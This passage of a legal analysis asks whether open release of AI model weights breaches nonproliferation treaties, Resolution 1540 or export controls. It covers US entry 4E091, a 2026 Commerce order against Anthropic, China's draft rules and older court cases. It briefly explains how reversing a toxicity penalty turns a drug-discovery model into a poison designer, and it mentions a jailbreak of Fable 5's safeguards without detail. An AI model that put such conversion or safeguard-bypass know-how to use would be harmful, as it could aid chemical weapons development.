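| NPT, Article I | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Making or acquiring nuclear explosive devices, or gaining control over them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Making or acquiring the agents, weapons and equipment that Article I covers |
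| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | Anyone | Any activity the convention forbids to a state, including development and use |
| Resolution 1540, paragraph 1 | Non-state actors that attempt to obtain or use the weapons | Every stage from development to use, for all three kinds of weapon and their means of delivery |

Article III of the biological convention prohibits giving a terrorist cell anthrax for an attack, but does not clearly prohibit teaching the cell to grow it. The article bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", and in the 2006 declaration the parties confirmed that this includes recipients below the level of the state. Its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations.

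The chemical convention, drafted two decades later, avoids the problem by using the word "anyone". *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, accordingly describes the clause as covering help with prohibited activity by individuals, groups or another state. The clause also covers help with development, the stage at which a model that can only produce text and designs is most useful. The biological clause mentions manufacture and acquisition but not development. Helping with a design is probably helping with manufacture if manufacture follows, but if a programme never gets past the design stage, the chemical convention applies to that help more easily.

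None of the three treaty clauses mentions knowledge or intent. The words "in any way" describe the form of the help and leave open what the helper must know. General international law has a default rule, set out in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act only if it knows the circumstances, and the Commission's commentary adds that it must intend to make the act easier. A treaty can be stricter, but it would need clearer words than these to make a state liable for help it did not know it was giving.

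Ahlström argues that "any form of support" in paragraph 1 of resolution 1540 must include goods and technology that could go into making the weapons, as well as money. That reading would cover an AI model, but it does not settle what the supporter must know. The Council limited the paragraph to support for actors "that attempt" to obtain or use weapons, which suggests that the support must go to a particular actor. Paragraph 2 requires states to outlaw taking part "as an accomplice", and under criminal law an accomplice must generally know roughly what the main offender is doing.

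The assistance clauses probably require knowledge, but what a releaser has to know is much less clear. Someone who publishes a capable model can be fairly sure that a few of its million downloaders will have bad intentions, but the publisher of a chemistry textbook can be fairly sure of the same about its readers. That general awareness cannot be enough, for the same reason that the NPT's assistance clause cannot cover every useful publication. Something more specific seems necessary, such as knowing that a particular weapons programme wants the model, or publishing a tool that has little use outside weapons development.

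### A chatbot, a virology expert and a poison designer

How much this matters depends on the model. A general chatbot that can explain nerve agents about as well as an encyclopedia is not a weapon under any of the instruments. It would be related material only if a list covered it, and a government would have little reason to add it because it gives so little help with weapons. A state could assist a weapons programme by sending it the chatbot for that purpose, but the same is true of a word processor. The instruments do not prohibit the chatbot's open release.

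Suppose a general model matches practising virologists on a demanding test of laboratory problems. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that general models already make biological weapons more likely. It argues that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning practical skill that people learn at the bench and struggle to write down. Its case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. It is debatable how much this case tells us about growing viruses.

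Even if the test results are right, the model is not a biological weapon. A human virologist with the same skills could do great harm and is not a weapon either. The model easily meets the part of the related-materials definition about possible use, but it must also be covered by a treaty, an arrangement or a list. A state could write a list entry based on the test, for instance by controlling the weights of models that score above a certain level. Unless a state does so or an existing entry already covers the model, its measured skill does not affect its status under resolution 1540.

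The test results do change the argument about assistance, because the developer can no longer claim not to know what the model can do. Nor can its government, if a public institute ran the test. But knowing that a model can help with a virus is different from knowing that someone will use the model to make a weapon. If intelligence officers told a government that a foreign weapons laboratory was waiting for the weights, and the government's own research agency published them anyway, the case for a breach of Article III would be strong. Without a fact like that, open release of this model is at most possible assistance, and the possibility is fairly remote.

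A model built specifically to design toxic agents comes closest to being a weapon or related material. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, warns in *Chemical and Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* that people could turn models for predicting toxicity into tools for creating new poisons. In principle, the conversion can be simple. A drug-discovery program proposes molecules and penalizes those that a second model predicts are toxic. If someone reverses that penalty, the program searches for toxic molecules instead.

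The resulting model does not fit the definition of a weapon. The chemical convention covers equipment for using chemical munitions, while the model is a tool for inventing what might go into them. The convention addresses the means of production under a separate definition of production facilities, which covers buildings and equipment through which certain chemicals flow. The biological convention likewise covers equipment designed to use agents, which does not include a program that designs a toxin.

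A model for designing nerve agents is the best candidate for related material. Brockmann and Héau note that software controls usually depend either on specific technical capabilities or on whether the software was "specially designed or modified" for developing, making or using another controlled item. Such a model would fit that kind of wording far better than a chatbot would. If a state's control list contained this wording and covered the agents in question, the model's weights would be related material there without a new entry for AI.

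The model is also the most likely of the three to count as assistance. The chemical convention forbids helping "anyone" develop chemical weapons, and a developer who releases a model built to design poisons should expect somebody to use it for that. Such models also have protective uses, because laboratories can use predicted threats to prepare detectors and antidotes. The convention permits that purpose, which might well justify building the model. It is a weaker reason for publishing it, since defensive laboratories could get the model through vetted sharing. A government that published such a model itself would probably breach the convention's assistance clause, unless the model's protective value was large and hard to deliver in any other way.

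A government that trained the model to obtain new nerve agents for its army would breach Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention before it published anything. Article I forbids developing chemical weapons, and designing the agent is an early part of development.

### When a private company publishes

Most releasers are companies, and the instruments apply to them only through national law. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities within its scope. This includes terrorists, but Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst observe that it is also wide enough to include ordinary businesses, such as a company that transports chemical weapons without government authorisation. Ahlström adds that motive does not matter, so the definition covers suppliers motivated by profit, like the network of the Pakistani scientist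 A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology. An AI developer could in principle be a non-state actor under this definition.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of the weapons in its territory and under its jurisdiction. It does not mention transfer or assistance. In their 2006 political declaration, the parties also called for criminal laws that cover a state's nationals abroad where its constitution allows, and for export controls that allow transfers relevant to the convention only when the "intended use" is permitted. No government could apply that check to an open release, because nobody knows what the downloaders intend. But this matters only if weights are relevant to the convention, and the parties have not agreed that they are.

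The chemical convention goes further. Article VII requires each party to forbid people and companies to do anything the convention forbids to states. This includes assisting someone's chemical weapons programme, so such assistance should be an offence in every party's law. Resolution 1540 extends the same approach to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires laws that cover non-state actors and those who assist or finance them, and paragraph 3 requires "appropriate" controls over related materials.

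A government that allows a company to publish a general chatbot breaches none of these obligations. Allowing the release of the virology model could arguably breach Article IV of the biological convention, which obliges a state to prevent the development of biological weapons in its territory. If officials knew that a model would make such weapons much easier to build, stopping its release might be a "necessary measure". As Özcan and colleagues note, no one can recall a model after its release, so the state would have to act beforehand.

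This argument deserves more attention than it gets, but it has two weaknesses. Article IV covers weapons made within a state's territory, jurisdiction or control, while most of the people who download a popular model live elsewhere. The article also requires only "necessary" measures, so a government could choose ones other than restricting release, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or securing laboratories. A state that allowed the release but took such measures would be in a better position than one that did nothing.

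A state could most easily end up in breach by permitting the release of the poison designer. If it had no law against assisting chemical weapons programmes, it would be in breach of the chemical convention and resolution 1540 before the company published anything. If it had such a law but declined to enforce it against a release the law plainly covered, it would be failing in its duty under paragraph 2 of the resolution to "adopt and enforce" effective laws. And if its own control list covered the model, allowing publication without any control would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, though governments often exempt published technology from their export rules.

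Paragraph 3 gives states considerable freedom, and a state might try to escape it by never listing any model. Ahlström points out that the Council set no criteria for what is appropriate or effective and published no drafting history, so in his view each state would essentially decide for itself. But paragraph 3 also obliges states to "review and maintain" their export controls. A government that considered AI models and decided against listing them would be meeting that duty, while one that had not looked at its list since 2004 would have more trouble claiming to.

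In practice, nobody is likely to rule on such a case. The United Nations describes the monitoring committee's work as cooperative and says that the committee does not investigate or prosecute violations. Implementation has also been uneven. Ahlström reports that, of the 129 UN members that had described their laws to the committee by April 2006, 80 had some export controls over items related to these weapons, and only 38 controlled intangible transfers, such as downloads, in which technology crosses a border without a physical object. States have passed many laws in the twenty years since, but they were slow to adopt controls on intangible transfers, the duty that matters most for weights.

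### Peaceful use and the exchange of technology

The treaties also contain provisions that favour openness. Article IV of the NPT, Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention all commit the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of materials, equipment and scientific information for peaceful uses, and give them the right to take part in it.

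These clauses support a serious objection to broad restrictions. In their 2006 declaration, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention said that nobody should use the treaty to limit transfers of knowledge and technology for purposes consistent with its aims. They also urged states with advanced biotechnology to share it with other countries, especially less advanced ones. Ahlström describes the export-control groups' alleged barriers to peaceful trade as a perennial complaint within the treaty regimes. If the United States and its allies banned the release of all capable biology models, researchers in poorer countries would lose tools for work on vaccines and crops, and their governments could reasonably complain under Article X.

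Defenders of open release would need more than these clauses, however, because each concerns a particular field. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention covers information about the peaceful use of biological agents. A general chatbot contains such information only incidentally, so the article has little to do with most of what the chatbot can do. It is much more relevant to specialised biology models, but these also raise the greatest worry about misuse.

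The right to exchange also belongs to states, not individuals. The biological convention has 190 parties, nearly every government in the world, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a guide for students, describes the chemical clause as promoting "the open exchange" of scientific information, but the treaty's phrase is "fullest possible". Two governments can exchange information fully without publishing it. A state that gave foreign universities access to a model through an interface, or shared the weights with vetted laboratories, would have a good claim to be facilitating exchange.

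The clauses are also limited to peaceful purposes. In 2006 the parties urged more technology transfer but acknowledged that advances in biotechnology could also increase the potential for misuse. In the preamble to resolution 1540, the Council declared that "goals of peaceful utilization should not be used as a cover for proliferation". Ahlström reads this as a qualification that the treaties' own clauses lack. But a preamble creates no obligations, and in paragraph 5 the Council decided that nothing in the resolution alters the rights of parties under the three treaties. The Council chose not to override those rights, although it could have, because obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other agreements.

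The exchange clauses are a good argument against banning the release of a model with large peaceful uses and a modest potential for harm, but a poor argument for publishing the model that designs poisons. For models between these two, the clauses give a government some reason to explain why less restrictive measures would not be enough and, if it keeps the weights closed, to offer foreign researchers another way to use the model.

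## When making technology public counts as an export

An export control requires a government licence for sending certain items abroad or to certain people. These controls already apply to files as well as machines, and they bind companies directly, so a government could use them on model weights without arguing that weights are weapons. An open release breaks such a rule only if the rule covers the weights and publishing them counts as an export that needs a licence. National rules differ most on whether publishing counts.

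### How export rules reach a file

Most controls start from a list of items described by their technical specifications, such as the precision of a machine tool. A model can be listed as either "software" or "technology", according to SIPRI's 2026 analysis of how these rules apply to AI. The simplest way to control models is to list them explicitly, for instance by adding an entry for all weights above a certain size. SIPRI suggests adding entries for particular AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU lists.

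If no entry names a model, the exporter has to work out whether the model is closely enough connected to a listed item. For software, the usual test is whether someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of that item. If a list covers torpedoes, a model trained to recognise submarines by their sound and steer a torpedo towards them meets the test. A general chatbot that helped the same engineers write their code does not, because nobody designed it for torpedoes. SIPRI warns that some governments apply this test more strictly than others.

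For technology, the test is whether the information is "required" to achieve or exceed the performance that made the item controlled. If a list covers machine tools that cut to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, the calibration method that gives them this precision is required technology. The instructions for the coolant pump are not, even though the tool would not run without the pump. Wassenaar's examples of technical data include "models", but this doesn't by itself show that the term was meant to cover AI. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, notes that the same word has been in the US definition since at least 1996. A model that counts as technical data must still pass the "required" test.

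SIPRI proposes looking at how a developer made a model for evidence of its purpose. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely be required for anything on a control list. Training data is better evidence, because someone usually has to select, label and structure it with a goal in mind. Many arms producers build their own data sets, which makes the purpose of the resulting model easier to establish. This method would probably cover an open model fine-tuned on labelled sonar recordings, but it would not cover a language model trained on most of the public internet, even if a navy later used that model in a submarine. SIPRI accepts this gap because controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

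The rules also cover intangible transfers, so emailing a controlled file abroad is an export, just as mailing a disk is. SIPRI points out that models are almost always transferred this way and that authorities rarely see the transfers, so they may need digital forensics to prove a violation. An open release is visible to everyone, though its recipients are unknown.

Finally, catch-all controls apply to unlisted items because of what the recipient will do with them. According to SIPRI, the two main triggers are use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Whether an exporter needs a licence normally depends on what it knows or what the government has told it. For example, a company would need a licence to sell an ordinary chatbot to a foreign missile laboratory if it knew the laboratory wanted it for one of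 these uses. If the company published the chatbot instead, it would have no particular buyer to know about. Even if officials warned it about one weapons programme, it could not exclude that programme from a public download, so refusing the licence would mean forbidding publication altogether.

### Exempting what is public and exempting publication

Export rules generally exempt software and technology that are "in the public domain". Under the Wassenaar definition, this means they have been made available without restrictions on further distribution, and copyright does not count as a restriction. Most open-weight models seem to qualify once released. Meta's ban on military use limits what people may do with Llama, but it does not stop them from sharing copies. A licence that prohibited all redistribution would probably take a model outside the exemption, even if anyone could download it.

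It is less clear whether the exemption covers the first release. British government guidance applies it only to information that is already public, so an intention to publish is not enough. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, exempt "published" technology and software, including any published by posting on a public website. They also exempt a manuscript submitted to a journal in the hope of publication.

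Suppose a model were on both the British and American control lists and its developer wanted to publish the weights for the first time. In Britain, the developer would need a licence to put them online for people abroad to download, because they would not yet be in the public domain. The government could refuse that licence. After a release, other people could pass the weights on freely. In the United States, the developer would not need a licence for the upload, because the upload itself makes the weights "published" and takes them outside the export regulations.

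Under the American approach, a developer may need a licence to send controlled weights to one researcher in Toronto, but not to release them to the whole world, including that researcher. If the purpose of the rule is to keep the weights from dangerous recipients, this is backwards. One reason for exempting publication is freedom of speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exemption as giving effect to First Amendment values, and American courts have heard several disputes over government attempts to stop publication. Another reason is that licensing officers cannot check who will download a public file or why.

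The British approach better serves the aim of preventing spread because it lets the government decide before publication, which can't be reversed. But officials have to make one decision for every possible recipient. If they judge that a model is safe with a hospital in Nairobi but dangerous with a weapons laboratory, they can't license the release for the hospital alone. They can only allow publication, forbid it, or persuade the developer to share the model with vetted recipients instead.

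Both approaches leave the status of leaked weights unclear. When someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, they became available to everyone in practice, but Meta had not chosen to make them public. The ordinary meaning of "available" suggests that people could then pass them on without a licence, but a government would be reluctant to accept that a thief can remove a control by putting stolen weights online.

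### The US control on weights of January 2025

The US government added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The new entry, 4E091, was part of the AI diffusion rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that the Commerce Department justified the controls by citing chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance and human rights abuses. The 4 in the entry's number stands for computers and the E for technology, so the department classed weights as technology rather than software.

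The entry covered weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open-weight model of the time, on about 15 trillion tokens. By this estimate, its training took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, little more than a third of the threshold.

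The entry also had two exclusions. It did not cover published weights, however much computation went into training them. Nor did it cover a closed model that was weaker than the strongest published one. The second exclusion made the control depend on what other developers had released. Suppose that one company publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations while two others keep their models closed. If strength is measured in training operations, as the entry's main threshold is, publication has these effects:

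| Model | Training operations | Status before the release | Status after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that its developer publishes | 3 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Free, because it is published |
| A weaker closed model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Free, because a stronger model is public |
| A stronger closed model | 4 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |

The reasoning behind this is that a licence achieves little if a foreign weapons programme can download a better model. The same reasoning applies if the published model comes from China, so if a Chinese developer published a model at 5 × 10²⁶, there would be no reason to keep controlling either of the closed models in the table.

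Training operations are a crude measure of a model's strength. A company with better data or a better training method could build a stronger model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations than a rival builds with 3 × 10²⁶. If the rival published its weights, a strict count of operations would release the company's closed model from export controls even though no publicly available model was as good. Comparing test results would avoid this problem, but officials would have to decide which test counted, since a model can be the best at chemistry and mediocre at programming.

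The exclusion of published weights matters more for open release. Under 4E091, a company might have needed a licence to share a closed model with a vetted laboratory abroad, but could have published the same model's weights without one. The officials who wrote the entry knew that anyone can copy published weights, and they wanted to keep advanced models from people who might build weapons, yet they did not restrict open release. This is fairly strong evidence that they did not treat it as a prohibited form of proliferation, though they may have thought that the benefits outweighed the risk, or that no open model was yet dangerous enough to restrict.

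Entry 4E091 covered transfers of model weights. It did not cover a foreign customer who used a closed model through an interface, because that customer received no weights. A developer that copied its weights to a data centre abroad would have been exporting them, even if it gave no one else access to them.

Writers disagree about what later happened to the rule. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office in January 2025. That is too early, since other accounts date the decision to May. The Harvard Law Review essay says that Commerce rescinded the rule in May, but it relies on a press release announcing the rescission. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says, more carefully, that Commerce announced in May 2025 that it "would rescind" the rule. Mayer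 Brown, writing in 2026, refers to a "non-enforcement policy".

These accounts are consistent if Commerce announced a repeal and stopped enforcing the rule without formally removing it. US agencies normally have to publish a repeal before it takes effect, and a policy of not enforcing a rule would be pointless if the rule were already gone. Most likely, 4E091 has had no practical effect since May 2025 but formally remained in the regulations for at least some time after that. A later administration could find it easier to revive an entry that nobody had deleted than to write a new one.

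### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law in a way it had not tried before. It ordered Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The order covered even foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice.

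The order was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it needs a licence for something. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce did not publish the letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

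The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, which it believed would give users access to dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find too. The government may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

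Anthropic's customers never had the weights, so the order makes sense as an export control only if using a model can itself be an export. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts the letter covered: taking the model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil. Typing a question into a web page does not clearly fall under any of these.

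The best evidence that Commerce meant to include such use is a second letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on 26 June to ease the order. He allowed "certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", as quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the legal effect, which was that exporting or transferring the model to those partners no longer required a licence. Lutnick evidently regarded giving someone access to the model and exporting it to them as the same thing.

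This reading is hard to reconcile with the department's earlier position. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in 2026. That January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Members would have had little reason to vote for it if the bureau already had that power.

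The Harvard Law Review essay also argues that chatting with Fable 5 does not "release" its technology, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because that reveals nothing.

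Commerce could answer that access to a model passes on some of its ability even without the file, because a user can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software, which programmers write as human-readable source code and then convert into object code for a computer to run. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but releasing object code to a foreign person in the United States is still not a deemed export. This is a good argument about the regulation as written, but it is less persuasive about risk, because distillation may be a much more practical way to obtain a model's abilities than reverse engineering is to obtain a program's source code.

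Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which export controls apply to the model's answers. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a cyber weapon, the answer may itself be controlled technology, and it does cross the border. An earlier Just Security article on model outputs similarly argues that leading models can probably generate controlled technical information, and that restricting weights does nothing to prevent this.

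The theory about answers fits the existing definitions better than the theory about access. It also matches the NPT's assistance clause, which a government could breach by sending only a model's answers. But it would justify controls only on particular answers, whereas Commerce blocked every foreign user from asking about anything. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review essay also points out that the letter did not identify any controlled item the answers would help someone develop.

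The legal grounds were also narrow for such a broad order. It relied on a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. That rule does not obviously justify a ban on Canadians. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

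On 23 June, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for both models. The withdrawal made it less likely that a court would decide whether access is an export, and Commerce had not renounced the theory that it is.

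The order did not cover open-weight models. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities as Anthropic's. Even if they did, Commerce could not easily have treated them in the same way, because the military-intelligence rule covers only items subject to the EAR, and published software is not. The government had therefore restricted the route that leaves the developer with the most control, while its regulations exempted open release, which leaves the developer with none.

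The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the publication exemption as a defence for software it had disseminated widely. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic had offered hundreds of millions of people access to a model without giving any of them a copy they could pass on.

Hoefer describes two approaches to restricting models. A government can restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary could already get elsewhere, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. Entry 4E091 followed the first approach by exempting closed models weaker than the best published one. The June order looks more like the second, since Anthropic claimed that other public models could do the same things and Commerce acted anyway. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, because "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". In that sentence,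 "proliferated" refers to the capability, whether or not anyone receives the weights. By that usage, closed models served to the public can proliferate too, so the word no longer distinguishes open release from closed.

### China's draft of October 2026

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese export rules could matter more for open release than American ones. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 23 of them concern AI.

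ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights of an advanced model. The same would apply to its source code, architecture designs and training techniques. A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of these thresholds:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for this purpose are its weights.
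- It is among the world's top ten on a public ranking of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some similar measure.

The threshold for operations is the same as in 4E091, but it would have covered no Chinese model when the ministries proposed it. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold for parameters already covered four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. For example, a model with 2 trillion weights might use only 50 billion at a time. By the usual estimate, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold for operations, but the model would still meet the threshold for parameters.

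The ranking threshold is the vaguest because the draft does not name a ranking body and the rankings often disagree. A small model could qualify by doing well on one narrow measure. The accounts differ on the role of "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. The Straits Times describes the size threshold as applying to models trained on such data. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* treats these models as a separate group, and ChinaTalk does not make important data a condition for the three thresholds. If the last two accounts are right, a developer could not escape the control just by avoiding important data.

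The draft restricts the transfer of weights and largely leaves access alone. Shivam reports that, according to the commerce ministry, access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and mobile applications would stay outside the restrictions. But deploying a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export even if the Chinese provider owned the server, though in that case the licence could be automatic. Weights could therefore be exported without any foreigner gaining possession of them. This resembles the wider reading of "transfer" in the dispute over nuclear sharing, under which basing a bomb abroad counts as a transfer.

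For open release, the draft resembles the British approach more than the American one. It would exclude technology that is already public, so people could keep using the Chinese weights they had downloaded. The exclusion would not cover the first release of a new model above the thresholds, because the model would not yet be public. The ministry has said that exports of open-source AI would still need a licence, with immediate clearance once the developer files. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, thinks it is unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, the requirement is closer to a duty to notify the government than to a restriction. Officials would still have a chance to intervene before the weights go online, and they could make clearance slower later.

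| Measure | Does publishing covered weights need a licence? | Does moving them to the developer's own server abroad? | Does foreign use through an interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US entry 4E091 (2025, not enforced) | No | Yes, unless an exception applies | No |
| US order to Anthropic (June 2026, withdrawn) | Doubtful, because the EAR exempt published software | Yes | Yes, as Commerce applied it |
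| China's draft (October 2026) | Yes, with immediate clearance promised | Yes, possibly automatic | No, for the services the ministry exempted |

Before the final rules were issued, the ministries required Chinese companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, starting on 16 October. Exports already under way also had to be registered. According to ChinaTalk, the triggers for registration include selling or licensing a technology abroad and letting a foreign company take control of it. A free public download does not fit any of these exactly. But an open-weight licence does grant rights to people abroad, and the registration form covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open-sourcing.

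The ministries invited comments until 15 November 2026, and the interim registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The draft gave developers a reason to publish their largest models quickly, because the final rules would not cover weights that were public before them. The parameter threshold would affect more releases over time. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

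Governments restrict exports to keep a commercial lead as well as to keep weapons from spreading, so a licence requirement does not show that a government regards open release as proliferation. The ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would use these models to attack infrastructure, a typical nonproliferation concern. But ChinaTalk classes the controls on advanced models mainly as intellectual property protection, and the same draft covers production technology for solar panels. If a model that China listed for commercial reasons could also help someone design a weapon, its weights could still become "related materials" under resolution 1540, at least in China.

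## Earlier disputes over publishing dangerous information

Governments tried to stop dangerous publications long before anyone proposed a licence for model weights. Four of those attempts went to court, over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, encryption software, a research paper on bird flu, and computer files for making guns. In all four, the publisher wanted to reach everybody and had chosen no particular recipient. Open release of model weights also has no chosen recipient, which makes it hard to say whether it is a transfer.

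### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for the American political magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and that printing them would undermine American efforts against nuclear proliferation. It offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to print the article unchanged, and the government sued.

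The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to communicate, transmit or disclose "restricted data" with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified, with no exception for facts that a private citizen has worked out. The magazine answered that Morland's information was already public and invoked the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and the press. American courts presume that a ban imposed before publication, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional.

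In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the trial judge (Warren, 1979) granted a preliminary injunction, a ban pending a full trial. He held that the Act's three verbs include publishing in a magazine. This gives some support to the view that one can transfer a thing to the public, though "disclose" fits publication more naturally than "transfer" does.

Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. The Secretary of State had told the court that publication would increase thermonuclear proliferation. That wording treats publication as a cause of proliferation, which happens later, when another country gets the bomb. Warren also reasoned that wrongly allowing publication would be the worse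 mistake, because it could lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could correct, whereas a later court could correct a wrongful ban.

In June the magazine tried again to have the injunction lifted. By then other publications had printed pieces on the same subject. Government documents containing the key concepts had also been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, for several years because of a declassification error. Warren refused in a second order. He found the other articles too vague to matter and held that the government's mistake had not put the secrets in the public domain. The same reasoning would help a government that wanted to keep controlling leaked weights, although Warren was dealing with classified information, and a company's weights ordinarily are not classified.

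The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled on the injunction. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979. That leaves only one trial judge's provisional view, which is weak authority for a ban. The injunction also failed in practice, because it bound one magazine while other people could work out the same facts. A ban on releasing weights might stay effective for longer, because nobody can reconstruct a model through library research alone. They would also have to pay to train it.

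### Encryption software

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations, in source code and in a set of English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, it told him that Snuffle was a munition and that all three required a licence. He sued, and in 1995 the department dropped its claim over the paper.

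In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose new rules were stricter for encryption than for other software and did not exempt it when it was publicly available. Posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could open counted as an export, but selling a book containing the same code in print did not. A State Department official told the court that the "proliferation" of encryption products would make it harder for the United States to read foreign communications. He meant the spread of the product itself to new users, whoever they were. This is much closer to what people now mean by the proliferation of open models than the Secretary of State's usage was in 1979.

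A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, explained that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. The panel found the licensing scheme invalid because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no firm deadline once a case reached the President, and no court could review a refusal.

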